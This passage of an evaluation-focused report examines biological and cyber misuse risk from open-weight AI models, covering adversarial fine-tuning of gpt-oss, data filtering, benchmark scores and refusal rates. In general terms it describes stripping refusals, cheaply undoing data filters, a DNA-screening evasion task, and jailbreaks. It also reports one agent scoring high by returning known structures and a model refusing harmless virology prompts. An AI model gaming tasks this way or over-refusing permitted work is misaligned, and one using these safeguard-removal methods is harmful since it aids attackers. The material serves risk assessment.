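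For gpt-oss, the fitted curve reaches 75% after 367 attempts, but this is an extrapolation using a method OpenAI calls naive. OpenAI notes that hundreds of attempts may be practical for a well-resourced attacker searching open-source code for flaws on private machines. The same number of attempts against a live system would probably attract attention, so the estimate is more reassuring about intrusions into defended networks than about the search for new vulnerabilities.

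### Why training helped more in biology

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to removing refusals and adding web browsing, and their scores at each stage support this. Removing refusals accounted for 62.5 of the 71.5 points on Gryphon Free Response, and browsing accounted for nearly all the improvement on Tacit Knowledge. The biology training that followed added 0.3 to 4.6 points, depending on the test.

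Most of the dangerous knowledge the tests measured was thus already in the model or on the web, so an attacker with much less than a million dollars might get most of the same gain. The expensive part of the training was aimed at finding errors in protocols, and the model remained far below the experts at that task.

Neither removing refusals nor browsing helped much on the cyber tests. The released gpt-oss never refused them. Even after training, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing produced useful information in only 4%.

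Most of the model's failures at hacking came from general weaknesses. It misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools, made poor use of hints and gave up on promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on general tool use, so a few hundred extra challenges did little to correct these habits. The team also tried training on successful solutions from another model and having gpt-oss choose the best of several possible next steps, but none of these methods added more than four percentage points.

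This explanation is a reason to expect the cyber result to become outdated quickly. If general weaknesses were holding gpt-oss back, a later open model that is better at long tasks could be much better at hacking, even if no one trained it to hack.

### How close the study came to the worst case

This kind of study can show that a model reaches a certain level, but it can't prove that nobody will take the model further. Wallace and colleagues list several ways they may have fallen short. Their training data was fairly small and had gaps. The cyber set, for example, covered cryptography well but contained no real, previously unknown software flaws. Their tools were simple, while other researchers had improved results by having one model plan an attack and delegate the steps to other models. They also didn't try a further round of the broad initial training that gives a model most of its knowledge.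 Doing so might have restored some of the hazardous material OpenAI had filtered out.

OpenAI tested whether using more computation to answer each question would improve the model's biology scores. The model answered each question many times and its most common answer was used, but scores didn't rise. This is some evidence that one easy way to improve performance doesn't work. OpenAI did not test the effect of better data here, which is where a patient attacker with biological expertise would have the most room to improve on its work.

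The measurements were also uncertain. Some scores had margins of error several points wide, and most of the tests used harmless tasks as proxies for dangerous ones.

Finally, Wallace and colleagues warned against relying only on comparisons with existing open models, because a series of releases could each add little and still bring open-weight models to High or Critical. The study's own conclusion still relied on such a comparison. In the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they wrote that the results had led them to believe the "net new harm" from the release was limited.

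### METR's review

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and the research organisation METR to review the method. These outside reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as highly urgent.

METR published an account of its own review. It had made 17 recommendations, six of them highly urgent, and judged that OpenAI had fully carried out five of those six. The changes were substantial:

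- An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected the test and ran all the models again.
- OpenAI added the training data on errors in protocols.
- It stated its assumptions about the adversary's money, skills and data.
- It reported results with refusals removed, so that readers could separate unwillingness from inability.
- It showed how scores changed as the model made more attempts.

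METR paid particular attention to ProtocolQA because it was the only one of the four biology tests OpenAI had used earlier on which o3 had not exceeded the expert baseline. Whether a model counted as High could therefore depend largely on this test. OpenAI was also advised to drop ProtocolQA from the assessment because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that it measured something the other tests missed.

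The sixth urgent recommendation was to publish clear criteria for High. OpenAI answered that it makes a "holistic" judgement that includes test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR asked again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not reveal them or explain how it chose them. This omission matters more than the others because outsiders can't check what ProtocolQA score would have changed OpenAI's conclusion, even though they can see that the trained gpt-oss scored 28.2%.

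The review had a narrow scope. METR did not assess gpt-oss as a whole or advise on whether to release it. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. The early results it showed reviewers came from applying the method to o4-mini, a closed model. OpenAI did not ask METR to consider actors with more resources than the assumed adversary, such as METR's example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains the model and releases the new weights for others to build on.

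METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve the published account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to how the draft and published papers differed on the criteria for High. METR says its conclusions did not change.

### Greenblatt's doubt about the threshold

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, accepted much of the study but doubted that it had ruled out High. In *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)*, he put the chance that gpt-oss would in retrospect count as having met the biological threshold at about 25%, and the chance for o3 at 35%. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

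OpenAI reasoned that the trained gpt-oss was weaker than o3 and that o3 was below the High threshold. Greenblatt's figures are personal estimates, but they show that he mainly doubts the second claim. Assuming gpt-oss could have met the threshold only if o3 did, his figures imply about a 70% chance that gpt-oss met it if o3 did. Settling his doubt about o3 would take better evidence of what o3 allowed novices to do and a public definition of High, rather than better fine-tuning experiments on gpt-oss.

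OpenAI offers little in reply to this. Wallace and colleagues assumed that o3 was below High and wrote that they weren't trying to make a final determination about gpt-oss. Greenblatt was applying to gpt-oss much the same precautionary standard that OpenAI had used for ChatGPT agent less than three weeks earlier.

He also suspected that OpenAI had put only low to moderate effort into bringing out the model's biological abilities, without a dedicated research programme. The paper offers more of an answer to this objection. OpenAI had a powerful training system and added data for the model's weakest skill, yet scores on the protocol tests hardly moved. But OpenAI had also named limited data as a weakness, so Greenblatt's objection still has some force.

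Greenblatt agreed that gpt-oss was not much more useful for biological misuse than other open models. He considered the absolute level of risk more important than this comparison, since developers who compare themselves only with one another could end up in a race to the bottom. Wallace and colleagues had given a similar warning. Greenblatt still tentatively supported the release. He guessed that, averaged over possible outcomes, it would cause around 2,000 deaths from bioterrorism but save more lives in the long term, partly by helping safety research.

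One reader replied that gpt-oss posed almost no risk because it was much weaker than its benchmark scores suggested, doing worse on private and unusual tests and frequently making things up. Greenblatt found this plausible, and OpenAI's figures partly support it. On questions about people, gpt-oss gave wrong answers 49% of the time without web access, compared with 36% for o4-mini. However, browsing reduces such errors, and the trained version could browse. A tendency to invent facts would make the model a poor guide for a novice who can't spot the mistakes, and multiple-choice tests would not fully capture that weakness.

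### Later studies of the same kind

No developer appears to have published a comparable study for a later open release, whether a successor to gpt-oss, Amazon's Ergo or one of the leading Chinese models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model its authors knew of with reported tests of this kind before release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) treats worst-case testing with adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before releasing weights. It also recommends that developers consider other changes users can make, such as merging a model with another or editing its weights directly.

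Outside researchers have done related work on models that were already public. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues removed the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They then measured how much more dangerous capability each model showed in biochemistry and cyber. The increase was greater in larger models. If this pattern holds for today's much larger open models, testing the released version, with its safeguards in place, would miss more of the danger than it did in 2025.

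*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) examined Evo 2, an open model that works with genetic sequences. Its developers had left some hazardous data out of its training. The researchers found that more training might restore the missing capabilities. Even without further training, they could extract some predictions relevant to misuse from the model's internal workings about as accurately as from a model trained on unfiltered data. Because Evo 2 is so specialised, these results don't transfer directly to gpt-oss, where extra biology training added little.

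The gpt-oss results can't replace tests of newer open models. Amazon (2026) announced one, Ergo, on 1 December and reported that it had beaten the closed model GPT-5.5 on software tasks drawn from Amazon's own businesses. Amazon also promotes users' freedom to customise Ergo with their own data, which malicious fine-tuning exploits. Closed models have advanced even further in cyber capability. Wallace and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that the leading models were well below High, and thirteen months later OpenAI rated Astra Critical, a first for its models.

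Wallace and colleagues expected their reassuring result to be temporary. They wrote that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. They argued that, to keep releasing weights safely, developers would probably need new methods, such as ways to stop users from training a model for particular tasks, and society would need stronger defences against biological and cyber threats.

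## Whether filtering training data keeps a released model below a threshold

Removing hazardous material from the training data is the most durable safeguard yet found for open-weight models. A model trained without material on dangerous viruses might match frontier models in programming and mathematics but remain years behind them in virology. The general lag of a few months between open-weight and frontier models would then poorly predict when open-weight models cross a biological threshold.

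Filtering works only if the model continues to lack the filtered knowledge after release. Tamper resistance is how much effort someone with full access to the weights needs to undo a safeguard. Researchers usually measure it by training the model further and counting the steps (adjustments to the weights) or tokens (words or pieces of words) it takes for the dangerous ability to return. Safeguards added after the main training typically fail within a few hundred steps.

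### What a filter removes

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered data and removed documents related to biological threats before training the others. The strong filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which removed 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training. The weak filter used a small classifier in the final phase to recheck the flagged documents and keep those it classified as harmless. Even the most thorough filter added less than 1% to the computation.

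| Training data | Biothreat proxy, multiple choice (%) | Biothreat proxy, answers rated singly (%) | General tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

The proxy questions come from WMDP-Bio, a public test of biology knowledge that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

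When the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others, filtering lowered its score to about the level of guessing. On multiple choice, filtering removed only about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. General ability hardly changed.

However, the unfiltered model had little knowledge to begin with. O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test, and it was weaker than other open models of its size. A frontier model has far more general knowledge of biology, which it could use to infer what the filter removed.

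Some evidence suggests that larger models lose more from filtering. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found this trend in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. After they filtered individual words, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. After they filtered whole documents, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth. Kimi K3 is over 1,500 times larger than their largest model, so applying this trend to frontier models is a long extrapolation.

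### How much further training a filter withstands

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training had withstood. Training on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly weakened circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's processing of hazardous topics. The effect of filtering should therefore survive the ordinary customisation that sometimes weakens refusals by accident.

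Casper said in a University of Oxford announcement (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper is more cautious, describing 10,000 training steps as not very much in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 could probably run thousands more at little extra cost.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such training run takes about 10 hours on a single data-centre chip and costs about $50, and that undoing the filter would cost less than $100. If the cost rose in proportion to model size, the same run on a model as large as Kimi K3 would cost about $20,000. Even ten times that amount would be well within the million-dollar budget OpenAI assumed for its adversary in the gpt-oss study.

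The best argument for the filter's practical value is the difficulty of obtaining data, which O'Brien and colleagues expect to be a greater obstacle than computation. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and truly hazardous text would probably be harder to assemble.

Estimates of durability also depend heavily on how recovery is measured. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents from the training data of a model with about a billion weights. After training on only 0.1 million further tokens, roughly the length of a novel, the model predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. The filter in O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* withstood about 3,000 times as much text. The two studies used different subjects and model sizes, but they also tested recovery differently. *Deep Ignorance* used questions about facts, while *DETER* measured how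 well the model predicted medical papers, which may improve as the model picks up their vocabulary and style, before it learns many facts.

Glarou and Jaggi also tried a stronger defence, which repeatedly trained the model to do worse on some of the removed documents during its main training. Recovery then took 2.09 million tokens of text, twenty times as much as with filtering alone but still only about 0.01% of the amount used in the original training.

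### Information the model can look up

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and supplied the relevant abstract with each one, and the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences worked when the team both supplied the text and trained the models further.

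O'Brien and colleagues respond that a model adds little in such cases, because a person who can search for the passage can also read it. This argument applies less well to a novice who doesn't know what to search for or can't understand the result. OpenAI had also filtered gpt-oss's training data, yet web browsing improved the model's score on practical biology knowledge.

### Filters in specialised biological models

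Some AI models learn from protein or genetic sequences instead of prose. Developers typically release the weights of these models and have sometimes cited data filtering to justify doing so, according to *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI summarises its results on protein models as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable".

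For that study, Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the data. The filters ranged from removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the entries) to removing all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8%).

One test compared the models' predictions of how mutations affect a protein with laboratory measurements. The score is a rank correlation, where 1 means the model put the mutations in exactly the right order and 0 means no relationship. Removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the largest model's average score by 0.124 across 31 viral datasets and left its average across 186 non-viral datasets almost unchanged. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the filtered ones improved 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins and 99%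 as much on the rest. Filtering can therefore limit how much larger models improve in one domain with little effect on their general ability.

Losses for individual virus families varied a lot around the average. In the largest model, the researchers could be confident of a loss for only one family, and some others showed almost none.

Further training on the removed sequences restored nearly all the lost performance. The most expensive case took 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. On the same task, recovery took at least 30 times as much computation for a model with 3 billion weights as for one with 150 million, which is 20 times smaller, so the cost could become an obstacle for much larger models. The study trained only one model of each kind and measured skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

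*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports similar BioRiskEval results for Evo 2, whose developers had left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes out of its training data. On 16 datasets about human viruses, further training raised the 7-billion-parameter version's average rank correlation from 0.034 to 0.164. The extra training took 28.9 chip-hours, or about $116 at the hourly price used in the protein study. The result was close to that of a protein model trained on unfiltered data, but there was no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so the tests could not measure how much ability the filter had removed.

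BioRiskEval also showed that leaving a single species out of the training data gave almost no protection, because what the model learned about close relatives carried over to it within an hour of computation. Knowledge carried over much less between genera, the next level of classification. In one of the two virus families tested, 2,000 steps of training on the other genera produced no significant improvement on the omitted genus.

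Filtering results look better for language models than for biological models partly because the studies judged filtering by different standards. *Deep Ignorance* compared it with safeguards that fail within hundreds of training steps, while the protein study estimated the cost of recovering the filtered capability. The estimated recovery costs are similar for both, at roughly $50 to $120.

Filtering text differs from filtering protein data because factual questions depend on details that may appear in only a few documents, while viral proteins follow many of the same patterns as other proteins. A filtered protein model has therefore already learned much of what it needs to model viral proteins. In the protein study, even training on non-viral laboratory data recovered part of the lost viral ability. Public databases also contain viral sequences in the form the models use, whereas someone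 would have to find and check hazardous prose.

### Rebuilding tools whose developers withheld the details

Developers can also keep a biological tool's code and weights private and give access only to people they trust. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a study by AISI and SecureBio, tested whether AI agents could get around this by rebuilding the tool. Four agents were given training data, 12 hours on one GPU with no internet access, and either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing a tool.

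The three tools were ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences to fit a given structure; RFdiffusion3, which generates new protein structures; and an unnamed closed tool for designing molecules. The table shows average scores over three attempts, as a percentage of the original tool's score on one main measure.

| Agent | ProteinMPNN, abstract only | ProteinMPNN, full paper | Closed tool, full paper | RFdiffusion3, full paper |
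|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101.0 | 109.5 | 100.7 | 22.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.1 | 90.5 | 99.5 | 99.6 (looked up known structures) |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 87.1 | 92.0 | 99.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T (open-weight) | 67.9 | 76.7 | 99.9 | 18.2 |

No agent clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3, the most complex tool. GPT-5.6 Sol scored high by returning known structures instead of generating new ones, and Claude Opus 5's best results almost entirely lacked a common structural element. The 12-hour limit may have been too short, since the tool's own training code also scored zero under it.

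The successes should also be read with some caution. The main measure for the closed tool was whether its output consisted of valid molecules, and every agent scored close to the maximum. In 17 of 24 attempts at ProteinMPNN, an automated check found signs that agents remembered details of the original. The agents also received the training data, which a developer could withhold.

Even so, average costs ranged from about $13 to $31 per attempt, and two of the agents were open-weight models. The closed model Claude Fable 5 refused the task, but users can remove such refusals from open-weight models. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that agents could also help people modify existing biological tools to get around their safeguards. Filtering protects a model partly because retraining it takes technical skill, so this help would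 weaken that protection.

### Who filters, and what it can achieve

OpenAI, Google and Meta use some form of safety filtering, including for their open-weight language models gpt-oss, Gemma and Llama. Rathi and Radford report that most frontier developers do the same. Among biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, a protein model, were trained without viral data. The examples in these studies don't include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI or Z.ai, but that doesn't show whether they filter.

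O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none of the developers who mentioned filtering their training data had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked that the filtering worked. A mention of filtering in a model's documentation is therefore weak evidence that the model is below a threshold. Testing the filtered model with web access and after further training would provide better evidence.

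Filtering is still worth doing, because it costs little and makes a model less useful to people who lack the skill, data or patience to retrain it. It could delay when a released model gives novices serious help without retraining. It probably wouldn't delay a well-resourced group for long, and once such a group shared its retrained weights, filtering would no longer hold novices back. Maiwald and colleagues suggest also controlling access to the most dangerous data, which would make retraining harder with any model.

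Filtering also suits biology better than hacking or automated AI research. Much of the danger in biology depends on specialised knowledge that most users never need. Hacking and automated AI research rely heavily on programming and carrying out long tasks, which are among the main abilities developers are trying to improve.

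## What biological tests of open-weight models show

The leading open-weight models of 2026 score roughly twice as high as human experts on written tests of laboratory problem-solving. They match a closed model that OpenAI released in April 2026 on at least one test. These results are limited evidence about dangerous capability thresholds because most of the tests only require the model to answer questions.

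### How the tests work

The best-known test is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers practical virology, particularly experiments that have gone wrong. It leaves out overtly hazardous material, but the skills it tests would be useful for both misuse and medical research. Expert virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025.

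These scores look low partly because the marking is strict. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones. If every question had five statements and each was judged independently, someone who was right about 74% of the statements would score 22% (0.74^5), and someone who was right about 85% would score 44%. The twofold difference between o3 and the experts could therefore come from a much smaller difference in how often each is right about individual statements.

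SecureBio uses the same format for two other tests. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers routine laboratory methods. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers work with viruses that an expert panel considered especially worrying. A fourth test, World-Class Biology, asks for written answers to research problems that only a few specialists could solve. Other AI models grade the answers against a list of points that a good answer must include and errors it must avoid.

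The Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark (ABC-Bench) measures skills needed to manipulate viral DNA, according to SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*. It gives models programming tools and sets them tasks instead of questions. A model has to design DNA fragments that can be joined into a longer sequence, try to get fragments past screening software, and write code for a laboratory robot. The test takes place entirely on a computer, and nobody makes the DNA.

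Developers also use two older tests, LAB-Bench and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Leading models now score close to the maximum on both, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Labs Grade Their Own Biorisk Homework* (2026).

### Early assessments of Llama and DeepSeek

Meta's test of Llama 3 was one of the first biological assessments of an open-weight model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how pairs of participants had six hours to write a fictional plan for a biological or chemical attack. Some had only the internet, while others also had Llama 3. Meta found no significant uplift from the model.

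Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of the research organisation RAND drew a more worrying conclusion about the same family of models in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025). They argued that Llama 3.1 405B and two closed models could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA, and that safety assessments had exaggerated how much hands-on experience such work requires.

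Both findings can be true. Meta measured what people produced with the model in a few hours, while Brent and McKelvey judged what a user could learn from the model by asking the right questions. Neither study had anyone try the work in a laboratory.

Early statements about DeepSeek-R1 were mostly about whether it would answer dangerous requests. In a February 2025 interview, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the model was the worst his company had tested at withholding rare information about biological weapons. He added that he did not think models of that generation were dangerous yet. DeepSeek published its own safety assessment in *Nature* that September, rating R1's built-in safety as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. That rating came from general safety tests, so it is weak evidence of how much R1 could help someone make a weapon.

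### Scores of the 2026 models

*An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (2026) found that the open-weight model had dual-use capabilities similar to those of two closed models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Both closed models were about two months old when Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026.

In April, SecureBio compared pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 with leading open and closed models. The later version scored 52.0% on the full Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which includes questions with images. This was the highest score of any model SecureBio had tested, so the open-weight models in its comparison were still behind GPT-5.5 on virology at that point.

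GLM-5.2 came out two months later. The safety organisation SaferAI judged it to be a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biological and cyber tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains the widest comparison of open-weight models. Reflection tested its new model, Beam, and 12 other open-weight models on SecureBio's benchmarks, running each test three times. The table also gives SecureBio's April scores for GPT-5.5 where the two sets of questions are similar enough to compare. All scores are percentages.

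| Test | Questions in Reflection's version | Expert reference | Kimi K3 | Best open-weight score | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology (MBCT) | 200 | 33 | 59.3 | 59.3 (Kimi K3) | 56.2 |
| Human pathogens (HPCT) | 100 | 31 | 60.0 | 61.0 (Beam) | 64.7 |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14 | 47.9 | 47.9 (Kimi K3) | 53.2 |
| Virology (VCT, text only) | 107 | 21.1 | 50.5 | 56.4 (GLM-5.2) | Not comparable |

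Only the virology test's expert reference score is the experts' actual score. For MBCT and HPCT, SecureBio gives a reference score above the median of experts who answered questions matched to their fields. The reference score for World-Class Biology is above the average score of biologists with PhDs.

Reflection had an interest in other open-weight models doing well, because it wanted to show that Beam added little to what they already offered. But three of the four tests have fixed answers, so the marking left little room for judgement.

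Small differences between the models' scores mean little. On a test of about 100 questions, the choice of questions alone gives a score near 50% a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points either way. The margin for comparing two models is smaller if both tend to fail the same questions, but a lead of one or two points would still be weak evidence that one model is better. On HPCT, only one point separated the top five models.

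The virology test may also be getting worse at distinguishing between models. Kimi K3 scored the same on it as its predecessor, Kimi K2.6, and slightly below DeepSeek V4 Pro, though it scored well above DeepSeek V4 Pro on World-Class Biology.

All 13 models beat the expert references on MBCT and HPCT, so these tests can no longer show that a leading open-weight model is below a threshold. Low scores would have been evidence of that, because a model that can't explain why a routine experiment failed is unlikely to be much help to a novice, but high scores don't prove that a model gives meaningful help.

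### Tasks and planning

Open-weight models also did well at designing DNA fragments. GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Inkling 1T succeeded in every attempt that Reflection scored. Of the 13 models, 11 solved all ten problems at least once. An automated check tested whether each design met the requirements, but passing it doesn't show that a DNA company would accept the order or that the fragments would join properly in a laboratory.

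The screening task was harder. Kimi K3 had the highest average score, at 46.2%, and Beam scored 27.9%. Beam's average rose to 51.6% when Reflection counted only its best attempt at each problem. Someone who can run a model privately can make many attempts, although they would need a way to recognise the best one.

These scores depend more on judgement than the fragment scores do, because three AI models graded the answers. The test also had only ten problems, and the tested models worked against screening tools installed in the test environment, so the results can't be used to estimate the chance of getting past a real supplier's checks.

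SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 did better than the median human expert on all three ABC-Bench tasks, though other closed models equalled or beat it on each. Refusals make the closed models' scores harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 partly or completely refused the screening task in 23% of attempts, although it usually still submitted a partly correct answer.

Before releasing Beam, Reflection also compared it with Kimi K3 in a trial with 20 people who had no science or engineering background and no education beyond undergraduate level. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Participants had five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus, with their assigned model as their only source of information. An expert graded each plan against 14 weighted criteria.

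Eight of the ten people using Kimi K3 scored zero, as did nine of the ten using Beam. The average scores were 6.6 for Kimi K3 and 0.4 for Beam, but one participant's score of 56 made up about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's total. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift.

The trial is too small to support that conclusion. With one success among ten people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, and even a low rate could matter for a model that anyone can download. The trial also had no group working without a model, so it could compare Beam with Kimi K3 but not measure the uplift from either. It does show that most beginners can't produce a usable plan in five hours with a high-scoring model, which is a reason not to treat the scores in the table as a measure of what novices could do.

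Reflection did not test Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model in general ability, and nobody appears to have published a detailed biological assessment of it.

### How far behind open models are in biology

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts closed models only about four months ahead of open-weight models in capability. That figure appears to come from Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate of general ability, which SecureBio's accompanying paper cites, rather than from biology tests.

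SecureBio could measure how far open models lag behind closed ones in biology. Its public dashboard includes a Bio Capabilities Index, which uses the same method as the Epoch Capabilities Index to combine each model's biology test results into one score. However, SecureBio's announcement doesn't give an estimate of the lag, and nobody appears to have published one.

Comparing Reflection's scores with SecureBio's April results gives a rough check. MBCT and World-Class Biology are the best tests for this comparison because Reflection used versions that SecureBio had released before it tested GPT-5.5.

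On MBCT, Kimi K3 scored about three points higher than GPT-5.5. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, and Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July. Open-weight models therefore took about three months to catch up on routine laboratory knowledge, or slightly longer if measured to the release of Kimi K3's weights.

The lag on World-Class Biology seems longer. None of the 13 open-weight models in Reflection's November report matched GPT-5.5, which was then over six months old. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had scored even higher, with 56.2% of its answers correct. By that measure, open-weight models were still behind a closed model released about 11 months earlier.

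That comparison has two weaknesses. GPT-5.2 refused about 16% of the questions, and counting those as wrong would lower its score to about 47%, roughly the same as Kimi K3's. Reflection also used different AI graders, and stricter grading could account for some of the gap.

The two tests may be relevant to different thresholds. Routine troubleshooting is closer to the help a novice would need to make a known weapon, while rare expertise is closer to Anthropic's higher threshold for novel weapons. Open-weight models may therefore be nearer to the frontier on the first kind of ability than on the second. But this comparison rests on one test of each kind, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since GPT-5.5.

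Refusals can also make open-weight models' lag in biology look shorter than it is. SecureBio reports that GPT-5.4 refused 35% of HPCT questions and Claude Opus 4 refused over 90%, but both beat GPT-5.5 on the questions they answered. Counting refusals as wrong answers would therefore make open-weight models appear to have overtaken closed models that knew more. GPT-5.5 is a better comparison because SecureBio tested it with its external biological filter switched off, and it refused almost nothing on MBCT or HPCT.

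### Whether the models answer dangerous requests

SecureBio built a separate benchmark, BioTIER, to measure models' willingness to answer. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts. Models should refuse 398 of them when the request comes from a general user. Of these, 249 concern the most catastrophic risks and 149 concern legitimate research that could be misused. Models should answer the remaining 144 prompts, which are harmless, though some are close to dangerous topics.

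*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models, giving each one every prompt ten times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the dangerous prompts, the highest rate of any model. Among open-weight models, the larger gpt-oss refused the most, at 47.1%. GLM-5.2 refused 33.4%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6%.

The strictest models also refused more harmless prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of these, while most of the 52 models answered over 98%. The harmless prompts it refused were mainly close to dangerous topics, so these refusals mostly hinder people with legitimate reasons to ask about subjects such as virology and biosafety.

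Reflection AI ran BioTIER again for its November comparison and found three open-weight models that refused more than half of the dangerous prompts:

| Open-weight model | Dangerous prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 77.1 |
| Beam | 64.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.3 |
| Each of the other ten | 35.9 or less |

Reflection's score for gpt-oss is 14 points higher than SecureBio's, probably in part because Reflection used different AI graders, one of which was gpt-oss itself. The new scores are therefore not directly comparable with SecureBio's results for closed models. But Reflection graded all 13 models the same way, and Muse Glimmer scored almost 16 points higher than gpt-oss. At least one open-weight model probably now refuses more than half of the dangerous prompts, which none did in SecureBio's study.

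This improvement does little to limit what a malicious user can get, because they can choose the most permissive model. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts in SecureBio's study. Combining it with five other models raised the total only to 388.

However, BioTIER counts any substantive answer, even a wrong one. DeepSeek-V3.1 is an older model, so its answers may be much less useful than a leading model's. Kimi K3 is more worrying because it is both knowledgeable and permissive. It had the highest score of the 13 models on MBCT, World-Class Biology and the screening task, and refused at most 35.9% of the dangerous prompts.

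CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 agree with BioTIER on how the model compares with others. CAISI found that it answered fewer sensitive biological questions than the other Chinese models tested, but far more than the American ones, and in greater detail. Publicly known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI measured whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave. It did not check whether the answers were correct or run a dedicated test of biological capability.

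The wording of a request also affects whether a model refuses. GLM-5.2 refused a third of BioTIER's dangerous prompts, but The Next Web reports that it refused none of SaferAI's dual-use biology tasks. BioTIER's prompts are direct requests for information, whereas dual-use tasks can resemble ordinary research. A model that refuses an openly dangerous question may still help with work that would be useful for the same purpose.

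Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals, so these results describe the model only as its developer released it. Developers of closed models, by contrast, can strengthen their safeguards after release. In Marshall and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the dangerous prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5% between May and July 2026. A filter on Google's servers produced almost all of the July refusals and none of those in May. Safeguards can also weaken. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7's refusal rate fell from 88.5% to about 80% in the month from early October.

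## Whether test scores mean real help to novices

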